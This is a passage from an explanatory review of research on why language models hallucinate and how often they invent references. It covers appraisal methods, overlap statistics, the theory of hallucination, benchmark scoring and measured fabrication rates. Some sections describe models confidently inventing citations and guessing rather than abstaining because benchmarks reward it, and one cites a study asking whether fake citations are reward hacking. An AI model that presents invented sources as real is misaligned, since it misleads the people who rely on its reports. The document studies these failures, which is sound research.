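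The broader themes are even less informative. In the team's table, 39 of the 42 reviews raised concerns about "data quality and reliability", but this theme covers biased training data, outdated knowledge, invented references, hallucinations and image models that fail on new X-rays. The team grouped lack of originality with trouble handling complex tasks, under "performance and capability". It also sorted the concerns by the profession that raised them and put Sallam's review under pathologists, although the records it covers include an editorial on cardiovascular nursing and recommendations from medical editors.

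Even so, the Newcastle team worked more carefully than most of the reviewers it appraised. It registered a protocol, searched seven databases, had two people screen every record and listed the studies it excluded. But two people extracted the data for only half of the reviews, and one person did the thematic analysis. The mistakes in the text affect the counts for individual questions but not the overall ratings, which follow from the table.

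### Is the checklist fair to these reviews?

AMSTAR-2 rates how far readers can trust a review's account of the evidence, so a review rated critically low can still raise a valid concern. For example, ChatGPT gave Manohar and Prasad references to works that don't exist, and flaws in Sallam's method don't change that. But readers of such a review can't be confident that it found the studies with contrary findings, or that its counts are right.

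AMSTAR-2 is also arguably the wrong tool here. The title of the 2017 paper that introduced it limits it to reviews of "randomised or non-randomised studies of healthcare interventions". It suits Saito and colleagues' question of whether treatments such as massage, exercise and light therapy help people with dementia. They rated four of their 12 reviews high and two moderate. Sallam was collecting opinions about a new product, and assessing the risk of bias in an editorial that predicts repetitive prose makes little sense.

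This defence is reasonable but covers only some of the failures. Any reviewer can write a protocol in advance, search thoroughly, ask a second person to screen the records, and list what was left out and why. In the Newcastle table, 35 of the 42 reviews did not get a partial yes or better for their protocol, and 30 did not for their search. In 26 reviews, the records were not screened independently by two people. A fairer checklist would drop some of the questions about trials, but most of these reviews would still do badly on the rest.

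### Why another team gave better ratings

An earlier umbrella review of ChatGPT in healthcare, by Iqbal and colleagues (2025), also used AMSTAR-2 but gave higher ratings, with five of its 17 reviews rated moderate, 12 low and none critically low. Under the standard rule, a moderate rating requires no critical flaws, whereas the Newcastle team found at least one in every review it assessed.

Part of the gap could come from differences between the reviews each team appraised. The teams searched at different times and used different inclusion criteria, so Iqbal and colleagues may have ended up with better reviews. Appraisers can also choose which questions to treat as critical. A different choice on the exclusions question alone would not explain the gap, because no longer treating it as critical would raise only two of the Newcastle team's 42 reviews to moderate.

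The answers also involve judgement. One appraiser might accept a search of two databases as a partial yes, while another might reject it because the reviewers did not explain why they left out work in other languages. Appraisers can also disagree about whether a review contains a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically. The Newcastle team recorded none in the reviews it appraised, yet two of them, by Patil and colleagues and by Younis and colleagues, have "meta-analysis" in their titles. An appraiser who accepted those titles would have to answer three more questions about each review. Appraisers can depart from the standard rule for turning answers into a rating, too. A team that did not use the lowest category would rate a review with five critical flaws as low.

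Agreement within the Newcastle team was very good, with Cohen's kappa averaging 0.92 for AMSTAR-2. Kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that colleagues who had discussed the checklist applied it consistently, but not that outsiders would apply it the same way. Neither team rated any review high, but the best test of agreement between them would be for both to rate the same reviews and compare their answers question by question.

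### Counting the same study twice

The corrected covered area measures how much a group of reviews overlaps, and so how great the risk of double counting is. In a grid of studies against reviews, put a tick wherever a review includes a study. Let *N* be the number of ticks, *r* the number of distinct studies and *c* the number of reviews. Then:

corrected covered area = (*N* − *r*) / (*rc* − *r*)

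Each study has at least one tick, so *N* − *r* is the number of repeat appearances. If every review included every study, there would be *rc* ticks, of which *rc* − *r* would be repeats. The formula therefore divides the actual number of repeats by the largest possible number. The result is 0% if no study appears twice and 100% if every review includes every study.

The 12 reviews covered by Saito and colleagues included 147 distinct studies a total of 176 times. That is 29 repeats out of a possible 1,617, or 1.8%, which is very slight overlap on their scale. They classify overlap of up to 5% as very slight, 6% to 10% as slight, 11% to 15% as moderate and more than 15% as high.

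The same calculation can be done for three of the reviews of academic writing, because they list the documents they included. Raitskaya and Tikhonova included 44, Salman and colleagues 44 and Shopovski 18, for a total of 106, counting repeats. Four papers appear in both of the first two lists: those by Jarrah, Khlaif, Mahyoob and Nguyen and their colleagues. Three appear in both Salman's list and Shopovski's: those by Athaluri and colleagues, Lozić and Štular, and Jenko and colleagues. No paper is in all three. That leaves 99 distinct documents, so the corrected covered area is (106 − 99) / (99 × 3 − 99) = 7 / 198, or 3.5%. Salman's list also has a 2023 paper by Dashti and colleagues, and Shopovski's has one from 2025. If these are the same article with two publication dates, the figure rises to 4.1%.

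Either way, the overlap is very slight by the usual standard, so these reviewers mostly read different papers. However, an average over the whole grid can hide overlap on a particular question. A sixth of the studies in Shopovski's review were already in Salman's. Both reviews cite one of these studies, by Athaluri and colleagues, as evidence that ChatGPT gets references wrong, so they are not fully independent on that point.

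The Newcastle team wanted to calculate the corrected covered area but could not, because it lacked a full list of studies for each review and so did not know *N* or *r*. Some of the reviews it covered gave the number of studies they included but cited only some of them, and three gave no number. After a manual check, the team thought that each clearly reported study appeared in only one review, but it still warned that overlap might have inflated the findings.

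Ten of the 44 documents in Raitskaya and Tikhonova's review also appear in the reference list of Hidayatullah and colleagues, which suggests a good deal of overlap. But that list includes background reading and papers on method as well as the 34 reviewed titles, so the ten can't simply be entered in the grid as repeats.

The formula also misses findings repeated through other reviews. Raitskaya and Tikhonova include a review by Shorey and colleagues and quote its statement that ChatGPT is useful for drafting manuscripts, summarising data and managing citations. Shorey and colleagues cite two sources for this, one of which is Sallam. A finding from early 2023 therefore reappears at the end of 2024, two steps removed from the original. The grid would not record this as a repeat, because the 44 documents include Shorey's review but not Sallam's.

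## Why do language models write false statements, and does limited knowledge explain it?

Reviewers often blame false statements on outdated or poor-quality training data, which is part of the explanation. Models repeat errors from their training text and cannot describe a study that came out after their training ended. But a gap in knowledge only explains why a model lacks the right answer. Whether it then writes a wrong answer or "I don't know" depends more on how developers train and test it.

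### How word prediction produces a plausible reference

In one example from *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a 2010 article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". It credited the article to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora and placed it in volume 12 of a real journal, the *Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice*.

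Niimi did not trace the model's internal calculations, but the model probably built the false reference roughly as follows, one part at a time, with each part likely given the ones before it. The requested format began with authors, so the model started with a surname found in marketing references. Chitturi and Raghunathan have written a real paper together, which makes the second name likely after the first. The title begins with the same four words as a real 2005 paper, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis". After "Using", the model could have continued with the unusual phrase "iso-value curves" or with a stock phrase that appears in many titles, and this time it produced a stock phrase. The volume number is also about right for 2010, since the journal's volume 9 came out in 2008.

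Famous papers are mostly unaffected by this problem because the same full reference appears in thousands of bibliographies, so each word strongly predicts the next. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 papers on 20 computer science topics, and 81 of them existed. Among those, the details were more accurate for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75) and almost word-perfect above about 1,000 citations. Niimi also found lower accuracy among references with fewer citations than the median. That comparison is less useful because it includes the 19 invented papers, which had no citations and so presumably fell into the low-citation group.

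The same pattern appears within a single reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that when the cited work is real, models usually get the title right most often and the DOI, a paper's digital identifier, least often. Much of a DOI is an arbitrary string, so a model that has not memorised it has little basis for predicting it. *GhostCite* (2026) ran the same requests repeatedly and found that real references recurred much more consistently than invented ones.

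### Why error-free training data would not be enough

To test whether false statements in the training data explain a model's errors, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume that every statement in the training text is true. They prove that a model trained on such text would still make errors if it imitates the text well and some facts follow no pattern it could learn. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

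Their proof links writing a true statement to the easier task of recognising one. Any language model can act as a crude classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements, and imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then:

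error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the true half of the test, which gives it an error rate of 50%. Here δ is zero, so by the formula the model's error rate when writing is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A direct calculation gives about the same figure,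 because a date picked at random is wrong 364 times in 365. If the model had learned the date, the classifier would make no mistakes and the formula would allow an error rate of zero.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), relates the rate of false statements to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 birthday notices, 200 of which concern a person whom no other notice mentions. A standard statistical estimate is that the next notice has a 20% chance of naming someone new. A model that imitates the notices faithfully will therefore name someone whose birthday it has not learned in about one in five of the notices it writes, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

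The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. The extended result also has small correction terms, which come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person. If 20% of the examples were birthdays that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model would almost certainly be wrong at least 19% of the time.

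This argument applies better to obscure birthdays than to references. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. They conclude that statistics alone do not force a model to invent references, and suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store them all. Niimi's results are consistent with this suggestion. A paper with several dozen citations should appear in the training text many times, yet GPT-4.1 often got the details of such papers wrong.

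Some errors involve no missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, although the correct answer is one. Models receive text in chunks, such as "EEP", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

Later work mostly supports the theory. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) show that false statements increase with the share of new facts in the training set, as predicted. The 2025 study also found that deliberately making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well reduced its false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove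 that more training data alone cannot remove hallucination from a model that writes statements absent from its training text. However, their proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

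### Why models guess instead of declining

After the basic stage, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This post-training could also teach it to decline when unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, admitting uncertainty could score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement.

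On a hypothetical 100-question test, a model is certain of 60 answers, all correct, and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it should get about 10 right and 30 wrong. If it declines to answer them, it scores 60, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
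|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that guesses scores higher, even though it gets 30 answers wrong and the cautious model gets none wrong. Developers who choose models by score will therefore prefer the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want this rule in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests for hallucination, because developers compete on the main ones.

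The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that benchmark scoring causes models to hallucinate. Training experiments give that claim some support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that models trained on school mathematics problems with no reward for declining became more likely to invent the use of software tools. It attributes this to the training having taught them always to answer, a habit that carried over to questions they should have declined.

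Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation on citations. The study asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for obscure ones, and some had no correct source. Overall, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, much more than asking for a longer answer did. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

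However, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the pressure to invent was greatest, and it did not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked, whether or not they have any. Naboulsi therefore calls the incentive explanation possible but unproven, and says proving it would require changing the reward during training.

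Current models do not reliably follow a penalty for wrong answers stated in the question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that when Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four leading models, the models declined to answer more often as the confidence threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

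Moon then tested small open models. At the 75% threshold, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which increases the penalty for wrong answers, then changed that share by less than one percentage point. This doesn't refute the proposal, because developers had not trained these models under the new scoring. But it does mean that a model that often declines isn't necessarily judging its own confidence well.

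### Four kinds of limited knowledge

The training cutoff was a serious obstacle to writing about recent topics. Awosanya, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article*, planned to have GPT-4 write an article on how COVID-19 affects bones and muscles. Their version had a cutoff of September 2021, and most of the research came later, so they abandoned the draft that GPT-4 was writing without supplied sources.

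GPT-4 cited papers from 2022, after its training cutoff, but all of them were wrongly described or nonexistent. Most of the papers it dated to 2021 were from other years, some as early as 2008, long before COVID-19 appeared. Awosanya and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT may have been aware of its cutoff and changed the dates to compensate. A simpler explanation is that papers on COVID-19 nearly always have a recent date, so a recent date was the most likely next text.

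The 2021 cutoff no longer applies. GPT-4.1, for example, has a cutoff of June 2024, and many current products search the web for later information. A cutoff still matters when search is off, the model answers without using it, or it finds nothing useful.

A model's training text may also contain little about the months just before its stated cutoff. People go on writing about a study for years, so a paper from the final month may appear in that text only a few times, while one from five years earlier may appear in hundreds of reference lists. Older text can also outnumber corrections, so if a medical guideline changed shortly before the cutoff, most of the training pages about it will still give the old advice. The effective cutoff can therefore be earlier than the stated one, and it can differ between topics. *GhostCite* found that the share of invented references rose steadily with the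 publication year the models gave, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Some of that rise may come from models putting recent dates on invented papers, as GPT-4 did with COVID-19.

Rare facts are a different problem, because models can fail to give them even when the facts are old and public. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had failed to store such facts or only failed to recall them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. A model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

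GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. For these models, rare facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be stored, but much less likely to be recalled. Many errors that look like missing knowledge are therefore failures of recall, which more training data would not necessarily fix. The test for knowing a fact is strict, though, because a model must pass all four questions. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which favours the models because developers are likely to include it in training. Models have probably stored a smaller share of what is in specialist journals.

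The title, authors and abstract of a paywalled paper are usually public even though the full text is not. A model can therefore cite the paper correctly but have no basis for describing its methods or the results in its tables, and what it writes about them may be a guess. Neither a later training cutoff nor a web search will give a model access to unpublished material, such as a company's internal trial data, so the user has to supply the document.

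### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval means giving a model documents or search results to draw on while it writes. A typical system turns the user's question into a search, selects the best-matching passages, adds them to the model's input, and asks for an answer that cites them. The model still predicts one word after another, but its input now contains the right words. This makes up for the training cutoff and for many failures of recall. It can also prevent most invented references if the system copies each reference from a database instead of having the model write it from memory.

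The experiment by Awosanya and colleagues shows which faults remain. When GPT-4 had to find most of its own sources, its draft contained 113 references. Of these, 19 did not exist, 31 had wrong details, and 30 were real and correctly described but did not support the sentence that cited them. That makes 80 faulty references, or 70.8%. (This is probably the "nearly 70%" that Shopovski reports from Kacena, a co-author here, as a share of articles. If so, it is really a share of references.)

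For a second draft, the researchers supplied the outline and the papers. Of this draft's 89 references, 18 (20.2%) were faulty, either because the source did not match the text or because GPT-4 had copied from it. Supplying the papers removed the opportunity to invent sources, but it did much less to stop GPT-4 from citing real ones for the wrong claims. The study covered one topic, with one draft of each kind, and used a 2023 version of GPT-4 with a PDF-reading add-on, so the percentages are not a guide to current tools.

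Awosanya and colleagues also describe how some of the faults arose. GPT-4 attributed statements to sources less reliably as they uploaded more papers, so they limited each subsection to eight to ten papers. When they asked it to shorten a passage, it sometimes moved several citations to the end of one sentence, where they no longer matched their claims. It also misread sources. For example, it reported the results of one animal study as if they agreed with the other studies, when they did not.

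Retrieval also makes the answer depend on what the search finds. If the best match is a retracted paper or an out-of-date web page, the model can summarise it accurately and still write something false. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds no clear answer, a model that has learned to guess can still guess.

One remedy is for the system to decline to answer when the retrieved passages match the question poorly. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool for tax documents that does this, and most of its refusals came when the match was weak. But a close match only means a passage is on the right topic. A question about this year's tax threshold could match a passage about last year's almost perfectly, and the tool would then have a real source for the wrong figure.

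## How often do language models invent references?

Language models invent references much less often than they did in 2023, but the rate still depends on the model and the task. The clearest sign of progress is a comparison of successive models given the same prompts for short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, while two models from 2026, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented any. In a harder test, however, 35% of responses from five models released in 2026 contained invented references. All these figures measure how often models invent references when prompted, not how common invented references are in writing generally.

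### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard

Walters and Wilder (2023) report the figures of 55% and 18% in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, then tried to find every work cited. As Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 43% of GPT-3.5's real citations and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. So about 26% of all GPT-3.5's citations and 62% of GPT-4's were real and had no substantive error.

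Other early experiments used different tasks. Athaluri and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write research proposals, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) had it write medical articles, and Gravel and colleagues (2023) had it answer medical questions with references. Mugaanyi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for five literature reviews in the natural sciences and five in the humanities. Chelli and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard search for the studies included in published systematic reviews.

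| Model | Experiment | Task | References counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3 series) | Athaluri and colleagues | Research proposals | 28 of 178 (16%) |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Medical articles | 47% of 115 |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Gravel and colleagues | Medical questions | 41 of 59 (69%) |
| GPT-3.5 | Mugaanyi and colleagues | Ten literature reviews | 27.3% in natural sciences, 23.4% in humanities |
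| GPT-3.5 | Chelli and colleagues | Systematic review searches | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Walters and Wilder | Reviews on 42 topics | 55% |
| GPT-4 | Walters and Wilder | Reviews on 42 topics | 18% |
| GPT-4 | Chelli and colleagues | Systematic review searches | 28.6% |
| Bard | Chelli and colleagues | Systematic review searches | 91.4% |

GPT-4 invented references less often than GPT-3.5 in both experiments that compared them. Rates from different studies are otherwise hard to compare because the researchers defined an invented reference differently. Athaluri and colleagues used a lenient test and counted a reference as invented only if it did not appear in a Google search and had no existing DOI. Chelli and colleagues called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. They would therefore count a real paper cited with the wrong first author and year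 as hallucinated, whereas Walters and Wilder would probably count it as a real citation with errors.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that 47% of references did not exist, 46% were real works with wrong details, and only 7% were authentic and accurate. Jung and colleagues quote the 7% figure, the most alarming of the three, which doesn't separate invented references from real ones with errors.

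Judging references by their DOIs can be misleading. Mugaanyi and colleagues found similar rates of invented references in the natural sciences and the humanities, but 61.8% and 89.4% of the DOIs, respectively, were false. Checking only the DOIs would have made invented references seem two to four times as common as they were.

### GPT-4o and o1

In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations from peer-reviewed sources. They chose three disorders with different amounts of published research: major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (distress over perceived flaws in one's appearance). For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments.

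The researchers searched for each citation in Google Scholar by author and title, then in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. If they still could not find it, they looked through the journal issue it had supposedly appeared in. They counted a citation as real if they found a publication that closely matched both its title and authors, even if other details were wrong.

By this definition, GPT-4o invented 35 of its 176 citations (19.9%). It supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. Checking only whether the DOIs worked would therefore have missed most of the invented citations.

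Of the 141 real citations, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI. GPT-4o got 77 of its 176 citations (44%) completely right. By the paper's own counts, the other 99 (56%) were fabricated or inaccurate, although the abstract gives the share as "nearly two-thirds".

The 19.9% is close to other results for the same family of models. The rate of invented references was 18% for GPT-4 in Walters and Wilder's study, 17% in the first draft that GPT-4 wrote for Awosanya and colleagues, and 19% in GPT-4.1's recommendations to Niimi. The topics differed, but in each study the model chose most of the works it cited. For that kind of task, about one in five seems a fair estimate for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

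Dashti and colleagues, whom Shopovski cites, found that none of ChatGPT's 75 references matched a real publication, a result far outside this range. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even if only 5% of ChatGPT's references on that topic had been real, a sample of 75 would have about a 2% chance of containing no real ones. The topic, the prompt, the model version or the method of checking probably made a large difference.

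Cheng and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 and o1, a model that reasons before it answers, to write manuscripts on healthcare simulation (training that imitates clinical situations). Jung and colleagues report that 60.4% of the references were accurate. The other 39.6% may include real papers cited with wrong details, so the share of invented references may be lower. Even accurate references often didn't closely fit the text, as only 22.2% of in-text citations were highly relevant to the sentences that contained them.

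### Twenty-six models on one task

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. None had web search. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked every model to supply the complete missing reference. They then used a program to search for each title the models supplied in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and reviewed the possible matches by hand.

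The program found no matching paper for 55.4% of the 24,518 responses. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. It averaged 35.3% among the five models first released in 2026, but those models differed widely. GPT-5.5, for example, could have invented references in at most about 24% of its responses, because 75.8% of them named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it.

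A model's size mattered more than whether it was proprietary. When the test included several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest always gave the fewest references that led to a real paper. References from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led to a real paper in 13.1% of responses, compared with 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, invented references in 33.6% of responses, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models. OpenAI's two downloadable models invented references in 78.6% and 89.2% of responses.

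A model's failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a reference in 13.0% of responses, and in 76.6% it named a real paper with an identifier that led to it. But it got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all right in only 19.9%, mainly because it got the authors wrong, so by that stricter standard it failed about 80% of the time. Across the 26 models, the most common mistake was to give the correct first author and make up the other authors.

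Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gave their details much more accurately. It got every field of the reference right in 54.6% of responses, and no other model in the test did better.

Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time because it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references, a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.8 is safer for a writer who won't check any references, because it produces fewer false ones in total, but a writer who checks them all would get more from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found at least twice as many real papers.

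The team had already identified 50 of the 69 missing references as fabricated in print, so they could test whether models repeat fake references already in circulation. The models rarely did and usually invented a different one, so a blacklist of known fakes would miss most new ones.

### Task, topic and prompt

Filling a gap in someone else's paper is harder than writing a review, because a model writing its own review can cite papers it has learned well. About 80% of the citations in the reviews GPT-4o wrote for Linardon and colleagues were real, but in the gap-filling test only 47.1% of its responses named a real paper with an identifier that led to it. Real papers with wrong identifiers also failed the gap-filling test, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Such papers would have to make up about a third of GPT-4o's responses to bring its rate of invention down to about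 20%, as in the reviews, and they made up only 12% of responses across all the models.

The 50 passages whose original reference was fabricated may have been especially hard. Some may make a claim that no real paper supports. The best response to those is to decline, but the prompt asked for a complete reference. Naboulsi deliberately created the same situation by including questions that had no correct source. A test with many such questions will find a higher rate of invented references than one that asks only about well-known work.

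The rate of invented references also varies by topic. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations on major depression (4 of 68), 28% on binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). This fits the explanation that models learn famous papers better than obscure ones.

The effect of narrowing the topic is less clear. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46% of its citations in the review of digital treatments and 17% in the general overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, it invented 24% in the review of digital treatments and 32% in the general overview. Scarce research would not by itself explain this pattern, because researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. However, the review of digital treatments for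 body dysmorphic disorder had only 17 citations, so one or two more fakes would have removed most of the difference between it and the general overview.

Linardon and colleagues describe an earlier test by McGowan and colleagues in which Bard appeared to cite more accurately on a narrower topic. None of its ten citations on hallucinations in schizophrenia was accurate, and several led to unrelated papers. On the narrower topic, the use of language software to assess suicidal behaviour, all five citations named real papers but gave the wrong authors. Fifteen citations are too few to establish whether narrower topics produce more accurate citations.

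The wording of the request can also raise the rate. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic documents that Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot produced under looser or stricter citation requirements. Documents produced under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while looser requirements more often led to unsupported content.

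This agrees with Naboulsi's finding that models invent more references when asked for citations. Many experiments may therefore overstate how often models invent references in everyday use. Linardon and colleagues required at least 20 citations in each review, and Topaz and colleagues required every bibliographic field, while an ordinary user might ask for neither.

### What web search changes

Most of these experiments tested models without web search, which many chatbot users now have. Aljamaan and colleagues (2024) scored the references that medical chatbots gave and found that tools with retrieval did substantially better than models without it.

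The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark of 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions from a second model. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking, also from late 2025, hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search.

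HalluHard covers hallucination in general, which would include false descriptions of real sources as well as invented sources, so its figures don't show how many references are invented.

Topaz and colleagues think searching a database could reduce invented references. In more than 40% of responses, the models in their study already named a real paper, and a database could supply the correct identifier. They recommend taking the rest of the reference from the database too, because models often get the co-authors wrong when they fill them in themselves.

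### How precise is 35 out of 176?

Linardon and colleagues' rate of 19.9% would have come out differently if GPT-4o had written another set of reviews. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. If *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of references, the usual approximation is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

*p* is 35/176, or 0.199, so *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.159. Dividing by 176 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.9 points, so the interval is about 14% to 26%. Walters and Wilder's 18% for GPT-4 is within this range, so the two results don't show that GPT-4o was better or worse than GPT-4.

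However, the formula assumes that the 176 references are independent. They came from just six reviews, in which the rate varied from 3% (1 of 35) to 46% (11 of 24). If the six reviews were a random sample of mental health topics, allowing for the differences between them would roughly double the standard error, to 6.3 points. With so few reviews, the multiplier would also rise from 1.96 to 2.57, and the interval would widen to between 4% and 36%. This interval is only a rough guide because the researchers chose the topics on purpose, but it shows that the study is better evidence about these six reviews than about mental health research as a whole.

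Topaz and colleagues allowed for this problem by resampling whole passages, which gave an interval of 50.2% to 60.5% around their overall rate of 55.4%. Treating all 24,518 responses as independent would have given an interval of about 54.8% to 56.0%, which is far too narrow because asking 26 models about the same passage many times provides less information than asking about many different passages.

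### Are invented references "a thing of the past"?

Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions of scientific papers, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" on its *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November. The best support for this idea comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) published earlier that month. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

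One of the 50 findings was Walters and Wilder's 55% figure. When Queen and Zou sent the original prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they found that the models rarely fabricate citations, "though some models still do". Because they reused the prompts, this is stronger evidence of a trend than a comparison between unrelated experiments. Benichou's comparison of GPT models up to GPT-5 also suggests that fabrication has become less common.

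Queen and Zou classified the finding about fabricated citations as "expired", meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained by 30 September 2026 on a trend line fitted to the results by release date. The original rate was 55%, so an expired finding could still mean a rate as high as 11%, or about one invented citation in nine. The rate for the best models seems to be much lower. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the results as showing that the current frontier is "at or approaching zero".

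Two other papers from 2026 report much higher rates. Topaz and colleagues found a rate of 35.3% for the five models released that year, and *GhostCite*, by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, reports rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

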